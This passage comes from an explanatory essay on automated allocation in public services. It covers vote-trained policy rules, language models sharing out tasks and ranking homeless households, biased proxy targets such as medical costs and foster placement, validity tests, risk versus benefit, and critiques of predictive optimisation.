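| Human referees with about an hour's training, paid £2 per vote | 62.4% |

Real people cast these votes with money at stake, so the votes are better evidence than a score in a simulated economy. The win over human referees is especially informative because the referees had the same goal as the system. They rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously from the little they had. But the learned rule did not clearly win everywhere. In the most unequal games, it won only 47.4 percent of votes against the rival rule that also used the fraction contributed, a difference that could be due to chance.

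A policy can win a majority without raising welfare, because votes, like the rankings in Arrow's theorem, do not show how much each person gains or loses. For example, Dana and Eli would outvote Fay to replace policy B with one that gave each of them 0.1 points more and her 4 points less.

The system's training had the same weakness. As Koster and colleagues explain in their preprint, its objective was the sum of the simulated players' votes. They calculated the chance that a player would vote for a new rule as

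1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is how much more the player receives under the new rule, relative to their starting coins. A player who gains 1 votes for the rule with a probability of 80 percent, and a player who loses 5 does so with a probability of 0.1 percent. A rule that gives three players 1 each and takes 5 from the fourth can therefore expect 2.4 of the four votes. Once a player is almost certain to vote against the rule, taking even more from them costs the system almost nothing.

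Karten and colleagues saw something similar when their simulated workers elected the tax planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility than the other two.

In the investment game, the richest player had some protection because everyone needed their contributions. When the rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. A benefit claimant or a defendant in jail usually has nothing comparable to withhold, so a system designed to win votes would be less likely to protect them.

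Koster and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider the danger less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged always outnumber the advantaged, but accept that elsewhere the method could favour a majority over a minority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, like those in many countries' laws. This would help, but someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and voting was supposed to relieve researchers of such choices. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policies.

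### Language models as allocators

An official who asks a chatbot to share out a budget may not state an objective. The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, tests how language models allocate resources in that case. Twenty models handed out tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were questions about facts and mathematics, and represented opportunities to work. Giving them to the most able recipients produced more correct answers for the money, while sharing them evenly gave every recipient a chance. The score for each of the 20 models was the number of correct answers per unit of cost multiplied by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient of the task distribution, a measure of inequality.

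The researchers compared their allocation results with Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first at allocation but 25th on Arena, while Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena and came 19th at allocation. GPT-5-High, joint second on Arena, came last at allocation. The researchers call chat ability a poor predictor of allocation skill, but their figures suggest that better chatbots tended to be worse allocators. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between Arena ratings and allocation scores is about −0.6. One reason was that the better chatbots relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how the recipients performed.

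The researchers also tested simple rules that need no language model.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Whoever has given the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Average of the 20 models | 0.50 | 53.8 | 24.8 |
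| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two one-line rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. This is partly because the models could see only the last three rounds, while the rules used running totals. Still, an agency that wanted a high score on this measure would have had no reason to use any of these models.

All 20 models shared tasks less equally than random choice, and all were more efficient. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that most models are utilitarian by default, but "utilitarian" is a misleading word for favouring efficiency. Utilitarians add up people's welfare, and in this test a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it receives. Efficiency instead measures the benefit to whoever wants the answers. The equivalent in a public service would be a system that saves the agency money and treats the saving as a gain for claimants.

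The trade-off also depended on the wording of the instructions. Threatening penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45, so an official could change who gets what by editing an instruction that seems unrelated to fairness. The models were versions available in 2025 and the recipients were not people, so the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model in late 2026.

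### Ranking people for housing

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank households for transitional housing, which is longer and more intensive than emergency shelter. They used records of 1,584 assessments of single adults, families and young people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records confidential, they ran two small models on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both already old by 2025. For about 40 percent of all possible pairs of households, a model decided which should have priority. The researchers combined these answers into a full ranking and repeated the whole process.

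The same model's two rankings often had little in common. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement between Llama's two rankings was 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. DeepSeek's figures were 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03. A family could rank near the top on one run and near the bottom on the next, even though its situation had not changed.

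The models' rankings also barely correlated with the official vulnerability scores (−0.20 to 0.22). This is weaker evidence against the models, because critics have found that one of the official scoring tools is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. The rankings did not predict well whom caseworkers helped. For single adults, the main official score ranked a person who later received intensive help above one who did not 69 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for Llama and 52 percent for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every method was close to chance. However, caseworkers' decisions depend on which housing is available, and the study did not track who benefited.

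A separate test used ten pairs of households from public data, which let the researchers use larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models saw only predictions of whether each household would become homeless again, seven of the eight gave priority to the lower-risk household. Only GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one. US homelessness policy puts the most vulnerable first, so most of the models went against that policy without being asked to.

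*Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways such rankings can be unreliable. A model may contradict itself within one run, by putting household X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. It may also produce a different ranking on another run. A program that picks a random order each time never contradicts itself within a run, but its rankings are useless. Repeated rankings can also differ because each run compares too few pairs, which may explain part of the instability in the earlier study.

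The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released by early 2025, on the housing records and on emergency hospital visits. Llama contradicted itself least on all four datasets, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings from run to run. An agency can run both checks with little effort before it relies on a ranking, even without knowing the right answer. But a model that always put the same group of people last, for no good reason, would pass both.

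## Choosing a measurable target to stand for need

Outside a simulation, an agency has no formula that gives each person's welfare. Many automated systems in public services instead predict one fact about each person, such as next year's medical bills, and officials use the predictions to decide who gets help or attention. These systems learn from past records, so they can only be trained to predict something those records contain. The records seldom measure need directly, so designers choose a proxy for it, and a system that predicts the proxy perfectly can still select the wrong people.

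### Perfect predictions, wrong patients

Suppose a health service has 60 places in a programme for very sick people. It serves two groups, A and B, of 100 patients each, with ten patients at every illness level from 1 to 10. Patients in group B get less treatment for the same illness, perhaps because they live further from a hospital. Each year the service spends 1,000 per illness level on each patient in group A and 600 on each patient in group B, so a patient at level 10 costs 10,000 in group A and 6,000 in group B.

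Suppose also that a system predicts every patient's spending without error. The table compares the outcomes when the service gives its places to the patients with the highest predicted spending and when it gives them to the sickest.

| | Places by spending | Places by illness |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 (levels 6 to 10) | 30 (levels 8 to 10) |
| Group B | 10 (level 10 only) | 30 (levels 8 to 10) |
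| Average illness level of those selected | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Their share of all spending | 52% | 49% |

When the service selects patients by spending, twenty group B patients at levels 8 and 9 lose their places to twenty healthier group A patients. With only 40 places, group B would get none, because its sickest patients cost less than group A's patients at level 7.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. Across all 200 patients, the correlation between spending and illness is 0.88. The predictions are also equally accurate for both groups, since patients in either group who are predicted to cost 6,000 do cost 6,000. But a patient with that prediction is at illness level 6 in group A and level 10 in group B. Hiding patients' group from the system would not help, because it could reproduce the gap from past spending alone.

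The economist Autor calls this label bias in his lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025). He writes Y* for the quantity an agency wants to know and Ỹ for the proxy. The two can have the same average, E[Ỹ] = E[Y*], even though the proxy is too low on average for one group (E[Ỹ − Y*] < 0) and too high for another (E[Ỹ − Y*] > 0). In the example, dividing everyone's spending by 800 turns it into an estimate of illness. The average estimate matches the true average of 5.5, but the estimates are on average about 1.4 levels too high for group A and 1.4 too low for group B.

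### Medical costs in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found the same fault in a commercial system that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health organisations apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the system's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The system used a patient's claims from the previous year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the next. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored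 above the 55th.

Black and white patients to whom the system gave the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The scores missed this difference in health because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination still kept some Black patients from getting care.

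To estimate how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it describes a hypothetical selection, not a change any hospital made.

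The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. One target was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
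| Total costs | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so a hospital that compared them only on how well they found expensive patients would have chosen the one trained to predict cost. Performance differed by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled, to 26.7 percent. That figure is more realistic than the simulated 46.5 percent, partly because the simulation used illnesses from the year in question, which no system could have known in advance.

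There were reasons to predict costs. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care, so even an insurer that cared only about money would have had a reason to predict avoidable costs. Choosing the sickest patients also assumes that they benefit most from extra care, and none of the three targets measures that benefit.

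The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. This difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

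The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients of its own and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the data and method but predicting an index that combined health with cost. This change cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 percent.

The study and Autor's slides, which were revised in December 2025, both end with a plan to build the improvement into a later version. There seems to be no public account of whether hospitals ever ranked patients by the new index. The 84 percent figure is good evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, but it is not evidence that anyone's health improved.

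### Foster care in place of harm to a child

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the proxy against diagnoses and blood tests. Child protection agencies have much poorer records of what they most want to know. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires them to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect, but they have discretion over the rest, about 82 percent of the total according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide.

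Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The system actually predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years, a description that an Associated Press story republished by the Pulitzer Center attributes to the county.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks explains in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* (2018) that deaths and near-deaths of children were too rare to train a reliable model, so the developers used foster placement to stand for maltreatment. The system therefore predicts whether the agency and the courts will place a child in foster care.

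Placement is an imperfect measure of harm. Some children suffer harm that nobody reports, and officials may remove others who would have been safe at home. Eubanks adds that the county's data come mainly from people who use public services, so they include addiction treatment at a public clinic but not treatment that a parent pays for privately. The target is also partly circular. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and children are normally placed only after an investigation, so the score can help cause the outcome that officials later use to judge its accuracy.

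Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details*, audited the tool using data and model weights from the county. The ACLU is a campaigning organisation and the audit is openly critical, but most of its figures come from the county's own records. The researchers argue that three design choices the developers treated as technical were policy choices.

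The first was to judge a whole household by its highest-scoring child. If three young siblings score 5, 10 and 18, the county treats the family as high-risk, even if the report concerned only the child who scored 5. Staff must then investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. In records from 2010 to 2014, this method would have labelled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap. The developers had mainly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although staff use it to make decisions about households.

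The second was to use as much data as possible, including records of juvenile probation and mental health treatment. Among reports about Black households, 27 percent involved somebody with a probation record, compared with 9 percent for other households. The audit also found that people with otherwise identical data scored up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a record of mental health or addiction treatment.

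The third choice was to raise a family's score permanently if a parent had ever spent time in the county jail or qualified for certain public benefits. At least one of the benefits markers applied to 97 percent of Black households and 80 percent of others, so for most families the benefits part of the score reflected a history of low income.

Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without these data and measured the effect by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a child who later enters foster care than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Removing the probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and removing the permanent markers had the same effect. The county could therefore drop either set of data and the model would perform almost as well on the county's own measure. But this AUC measures only how well the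 model predicts foster care placement, so the test cannot show whether the data help to identify children in danger.

The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply by publication. Neither the county nor the developers, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, seem to have answered the audit directly since. Allegheny County DHS had already defended the tool in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), arguing that it predicted risk better than staff had without it. The county also agreed with two outside ethicists that declining to use the most accurate method available would itself be ethically troubling. The county and the developers have also argued that the tool screens out baseless reports and lets staff concentrate on children who need help.

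The argument from accuracy works only if foster placement is a good guide to harm, which is the point in dispute. A better defence is that officials usually remove a child only when they see serious danger, and that no other target had enough cases. Eubanks herself accepts that the developers chose placement out of necessity. These reasons could justify using the proxy with care, but they don't justify telling the public that the score measures harm.

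The tool was still in use at the end of October 2026, according to the county's page. The audit examined a version from 2021, which the county had replaced with a third version by 2023. As far as the auditors knew, the third version kept several of the same design choices. Largely the same developers have also built similar tools for Los Angeles County and for Douglas County, Colorado.

### Whether a measure captures the right thing

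Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because they cannot observe things like depression directly. They look for two kinds of evidence. A depression questionnaire has convergent validity if its results agree with other signs of depression, and discriminant validity if it does not mainly measure something else, such as anxiety. For the Allegheny tool, evidence of convergent validity might be that children with high scores go to hospital with injuries more often.

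*Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions chose a target for a system to flag benefit fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as the target. A system with that target looks equally successful whether it finds people who commit fraud or people who struggle with forms. Investigators later found that the system's errors differed by age and disability.

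Checking a system against its own proxy cannot reveal this kind of fault. In the example of the 60 places, group B's patients cost less because they get less treatment. But every patient's spending would be the same if group B were instead healthier, with illness levels from 0.6 to 6, and received the same 1,000 per level as everyone else. The predictions would also be the same, so any test that uses only predictions and spending would give the same result, whether it measures accuracy overall or separately for each group. Yet giving 50 places to group A and 10 to group B is right only if group B is healthier. To find out whether it is, the service needs information from outside the spending records, such as blood tests.

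### Testing for the wrong target

Coston proposes a test of discriminant validity that an agency could run before using a system. The agency would check whether the system is better at predicting the things it should predict than at predicting something it should not.

1. The agency chooses at least one acceptable proxy for its goal and one forbidden quantity, all with yes-or-no answers. A law school might accept good first-year grades, good final grades and passing the bar exam as signs of success, and name race as the forbidden quantity.
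2. Using records set aside for the purpose, analysts convert the system's score s into a separate probability for each quantity. They fit the curve 1 / (1 + e^(As + B)), choosing A and B afresh each time. This puts the quantities on a comparable footing.
3. On further records, they calculate how wrong each probability was for each person. One measure is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
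4. With one acceptable proxy, they subtract its loss from the forbidden quantity's loss for each person and test whether the difference tends to be above zero. With several, they rank the losses for each person from smallest to largest and average the forbidden quantity's rank. With three proxies, that average would be 2.5 if the system predicted all four quantities equally well.
5. The system passes if the forbidden quantity does worse by more than chance would explain. Any other result is inconclusive, because the system may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

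Coston tried this test on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model passed when the forbidden quantity was gender, but not when it was race, which was the best-predicted of the four quantities for 91 percent of students.

The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. A useless model that gave every student a 93 percent chance of being white would have an average log loss of only 0.25 on race. On first-year grades, where about half the students count as successful, a useless model would have a loss of 0.69. A useless model would therefore fail the test without containing any information about race. The result also depended on the second step, since the model passed for race when Coston skipped it. AUC gives better grounds for concern because it does not depend on how common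 a trait is. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the target it was trained to predict.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS did not pass when the forbidden quantity was being under 25. Its scores predicted whether a defendant was under 25 almost as well as they predicted re-arrest (AUC 0.69 versus 0.70), so the tool may do little more than identify young defendants. The result for race was borderline. Coston stresses that even a clear pass would not make re-arrest a good proxy for crime, because many crimes go undetected and police watch some groups more closely than others.

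A system can also pass because the agency named the wrong forbidden quantity. In the example of the 60 places, suppose the acceptable proxy is an illness level of 8 or more. If the health service names spending of 6,000 or more as the forbidden quantity, the system fails, because it predicts high spending perfectly and serious illness less well. If the service instead names membership of group A, the system passes, because its AUC is higher for serious illness (0.92) than for group membership (0.72), even though it gives group A five sixths of the places.

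Both versions of the test require the service to have records of how ill at least some of its patients are. It can also use those records to choose a better target, which Coston recommends when a system fails the test. Coston warns against adjusting the model repeatedly until the system passes. A service without such records would have to examine a sample of patients from each group to tell whether spending is a fair guide to need.

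## Checking that acting on a prediction helps people

A health service that measured illness directly could find its sickest patients, but it would still not know whether its programme helped them. A prediction describes what will probably happen to someone. To decide whom to help, an agency also needs to know how much its help would change the outcome.

### Risk and benefit

Suppose a council has one rent grant and three households that might need it.

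| Household | Risk of eviction without the grant | Risk with the grant | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Lee | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Moore | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The Khans may owe far more than the grant would cover, while the Lees are one month behind and the Moores would probably catch up anyway. A system that estimates the risks in the second column perfectly puts the Khans first, but the grant lowers their risk by 5 points, compared with 30 points for the Lees. If 100 councils faced the same choice, they could expect 180 evictions with no grants, 175 if all ranked by risk, and 150 if all ranked by how much the grant would lower risk.

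Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, express the difference in the notation of causal inference. Let Y be 1 if a household loses its home and 0 if it does not, and let X be what the agency knows about the household. Y(0) is the outcome without help and Y(1) the outcome with it. Then

risk = E[Y(0) | X] and benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

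The two rankings agree if help works best for the people at highest risk. If the grant cut every household's risk by a third, the risks would fall by 30, 20 and 10 points, and the Khans would come first in both rankings. But agencies cannot assume this pattern. A 2003 study by Black and others, discussed by Liu and colleagues, examined a US programme that required some unemployed people to attend training and job services. The programme selected people whom a model expected to stay on benefits longest, but how long they were expected to stay was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them.

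The benefit of a grant to a household is much harder to estimate than the household's risk, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without the grant. The most reliable method is to give help at random to some of the people who might need it and compare their outcomes with those of the others. Without an experiment, analysts can compare similar households that did and did not get help, but they have to assume that officials did not choose between them for reasons missing from the records, such as how desperate someone seemed in an interview.

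Even the risk of eviction without help can be hard to learn from old records. If half of all households like the Lees received grants in the past, the records will show an eviction rate of 45 percent for them, instead of the 60 percent they would face without help. If all of them received grants, the recorded rate will be 30 percent, and the Lees will look no more in need of help than the Moores.

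A council that understood all this might still choose the Khans. They face the greatest danger, and many people think the worst-off have a stronger claim to help even where it achieves less. A version of the worst-off rule supports this choice, since helping the Khans lowers the highest risk in the group from 90 to 85 percent, while helping the Lees leaves it at 90. A council that adds up weighted gains would choose the Khans only if it gave each point of risk more than six times as much weight for them as for the Lees. The council cannot settle this with better data, because it is a choice of values. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons to put need first, but argue that officials should defend the choice on those grounds instead of presenting it as efficient.

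### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the class of systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They call this predictive optimisation. An example is a college admitting applicants based on a model's forecast of their first-year grades. The definition excludes admission by a fixed test-score threshold or by software trained to imitate admissions officers.

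The researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and chose eight with serious consequences and enough documentation to study. The eight include the Allegheny child-welfare tool and the medical-cost system. They also listed seven faults that they believe technical changes cannot easily fix.

| Fault | One of their examples |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student whom a model expects to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra support would achieve little |
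| The target differs from the real goal | Medical costs stand in for illness |
| The training data do not match the place of use | A lender knows about repayment only for people who got loans |
| Many outcomes are hard to predict | The company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a 2021 study found 0.63 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in Allegheny's |
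| People cannot easily contest decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People adapt to the system | Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every fault in every case. They conclude that the public should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer or agency justifies them. They offer 27 questions, two to five on each fault, and say that developers without satisfactory answers should not go ahead. They also ask, more basically, what a system should predict, how the prediction should inform a decision, and how that decision would advance the agency's goals. The rent example shows why the last question matters, since an agency could answer the others perfectly and still give the grant to the wrong family.

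The researchers rated the evidence as partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of case and fault, including all seven for a life insurance system. They attribute this partly to companies' secrecy, which is a fair reason to demand more disclosure but doesn't prove a fault. They also chose consequential, well-documented cases, which are more likely than most to have attracted critics.

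In defence of prediction, Johnson and Zhang point out that the usual alternative is a list of priority categories. Officials seldom test whether such lists achieve anything, and organised groups such as veterans can lobby for a place on them. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test categories too, and that simple formulas a clerk can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

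Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but already knows what an umbrella does. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case of this kind, which seems too strong. A programme in Los Angeles predicts homelessness and offers people a large cash subsidy, and Liu and colleagues suggest that prediction would be enough there if the subsidy works extremely well for nearly everyone, though the agency would still have to find out whether it does.

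Some programmes that use predictions have also worked. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven student advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advising and the data together, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed. Still, this kind of evidence could provide the justification that Wang and colleagues demand. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. The alternatives they suggest include simpler models, ending the shortage itself, and a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

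The four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* also helped write the more constructive paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposes that agencies study a new predictive system as they would any other change of policy. An agency would agree on its goals before looking at the data, and trace how a prediction would change a decision and how that decision would affect someone's life. It would compare the system's full cost, including staff time, with other uses of the money. After introducing the system, it would measure the effect on decisions and outcomes, by experiment where possible. This measurement is needed even when a system predicts who will benefit from help. In one earlier trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the job programme likely to help each client most, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

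### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin has used predictions long enough to test whether they changed anything. Since 2012, its Dropout Early Warning System has estimated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and race, and labels each pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools attend first to the high-risk group, about 11 percent of pupils, but lets schools decide what to do.

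Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. About 97 percent of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 percent of the high-risk group. The system's AUC was 0.80, so it ranked pupils well overall, but it was less good at comparing white pupils with others. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, it gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. Schools that worked down the system's ranking would therefore reach white pupils before others at equal risk.

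The researchers used the system's cut-off to test whether the labels helped. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating, and labels the pupil high-risk if the result is below 0.785. Pupils just below and just above the cut-off are almost identical, but schools have a reason to help those below it first. If the label leads to useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off.

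The graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A gain of that size would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate rests on only 1,888 pupils near the line, and the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harm. The estimated gain from moving from low to moderate risk was smaller, at 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

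These results do not establish that the system failed, because the main comparison is between high-risk and moderate-risk pupils. Schools may have helped both groups, and the study could miss a benefit they shared. Even so, nearly a decade of accurate predictions left no clear sign of better graduation rates. In a typical year, about a third of districts did not log in to see the scores, but the result was no clearer among the districts that did.

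Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average scores. In a test on about 40,000 pupils, they looked at the 11 percent each model rated most at risk. Of the pupils the full model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those the school-level model picked.

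The full model therefore found about 300 more future dropouts among the 4,400 pupils selected. But if extra help raised the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any pupil not already almost certain to graduate, helping 4,400 pupils would produce about 220 more graduates whichever model chose them. The simpler model also suits help that goes to whole schools, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

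The conclusion depends on help working equally well for both sets of pupils. The researchers found no sign of large differences between the groups, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out. The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. The full model gave about 10 percent of the test group less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, although the school-level model did not place them in its high-risk group. The method works in Wisconsin because the state's schools are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places as different as New York City.

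### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spare could improve its predictions or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to compare the two. They imagine an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can afford to screen a share α, checking whether each person screened needs support. The value of its system is the proportion of the worst-off whom it screens. They measure prediction quality by R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions account for.

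Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off fifth. The table gives results from the researchers' formula, which assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve.

| Share of population screened | R² | Share of the worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 69.0% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 54.4% |

If the agency screens another 20 percent of the population, the share of the worst-off it finds rises by 25.4 percentage points. If it instead improves its predictions enough to raise R² by 0.20, that share rises by 10.8 points. The ratio of these gains, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the prediction-access ratio, is about 2.4. The agency should therefore expand screening unless that costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the predictions.

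For small changes of equal size, the ratio is provably at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3 and 50 percent, and the agency screens no more people than it wants to find. Most real programmes fall in or near this range. Better prediction is worth most when the existing predictions are almost useless, or when they are almost perfect and the agency has just enough capacity for everyone in need.

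The researchers checked these results against German records of 274,515 jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each spell of unemployment would last, with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year. Screening a tenth of jobseekers found 28 percent of these long spells, and screening a quarter found 56 percent. An employment office would have to screen about 40 percent to find three quarters. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer long spells than the complex model, so an office could make up the difference by screening a few more people.

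This is good evidence for programmes where, as the researchers assume, screening does no harm to people who turn out not to need help. Child protection is different, because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family. The measure also counts how many of the worst-off people an agency finds, not how much it helps them. If the Khans' grant hardly changes their prospects, finding more families like them does little good unless the council can also offer something better.

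### Who goes without

Ranking people also changes how a shortage affects different groups. Moon and Guha (2026) compare two common rules in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. A hierarchical rule serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. A weighted rule gives each category a fixed share of the places, so every category gets some.

The main example uses October 2024 data on shelter residents in a large North American city. The hierarchical rule places families before single adults, and refugees are more likely than other residents to be in families. If the city can house only 5 percent of residents, 5.5 percent of refugees get housing under this rule, compared with 4.4 percent of everyone else. An official may see this gap of about one percentage point as trivial, but a resident who is not a refugee may notice that refugees have a 26 percent better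 chance of being housed. Giving 70 percent of places to families and 30 percent to single adults cuts that advantage to 13 percent.

Moon and Guha show that under a hierarchical rule, the relative gap can grow without limit as places become scarce if one group has hardly any members in the top category. Suppose 40 of 100 people in the first group are in that category, but only one of 100 in the second. With 41 places, people in the first group are 40 times as likely to get one as people in the second. If two more places then go to one person from each group, the ratio falls to 20.5, but the difference between the groups is still 39 percentage points.

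In the shelter example, however, the ratio stays constant once there are too few places for all the families, because it then depends only on how many refugees and other residents are in families. Moon and Guha suggest that people experience scarcity through such ratios, but they tested this with a mathematical model and did not survey people in shelters. A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. If a home helps a family with children much more than a single adult, the weighted rule narrows the gap but does less good overall. To know whether it faces that trade-off, an agency needs evidence of how much different households benefit.

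### Donor livers in the UK

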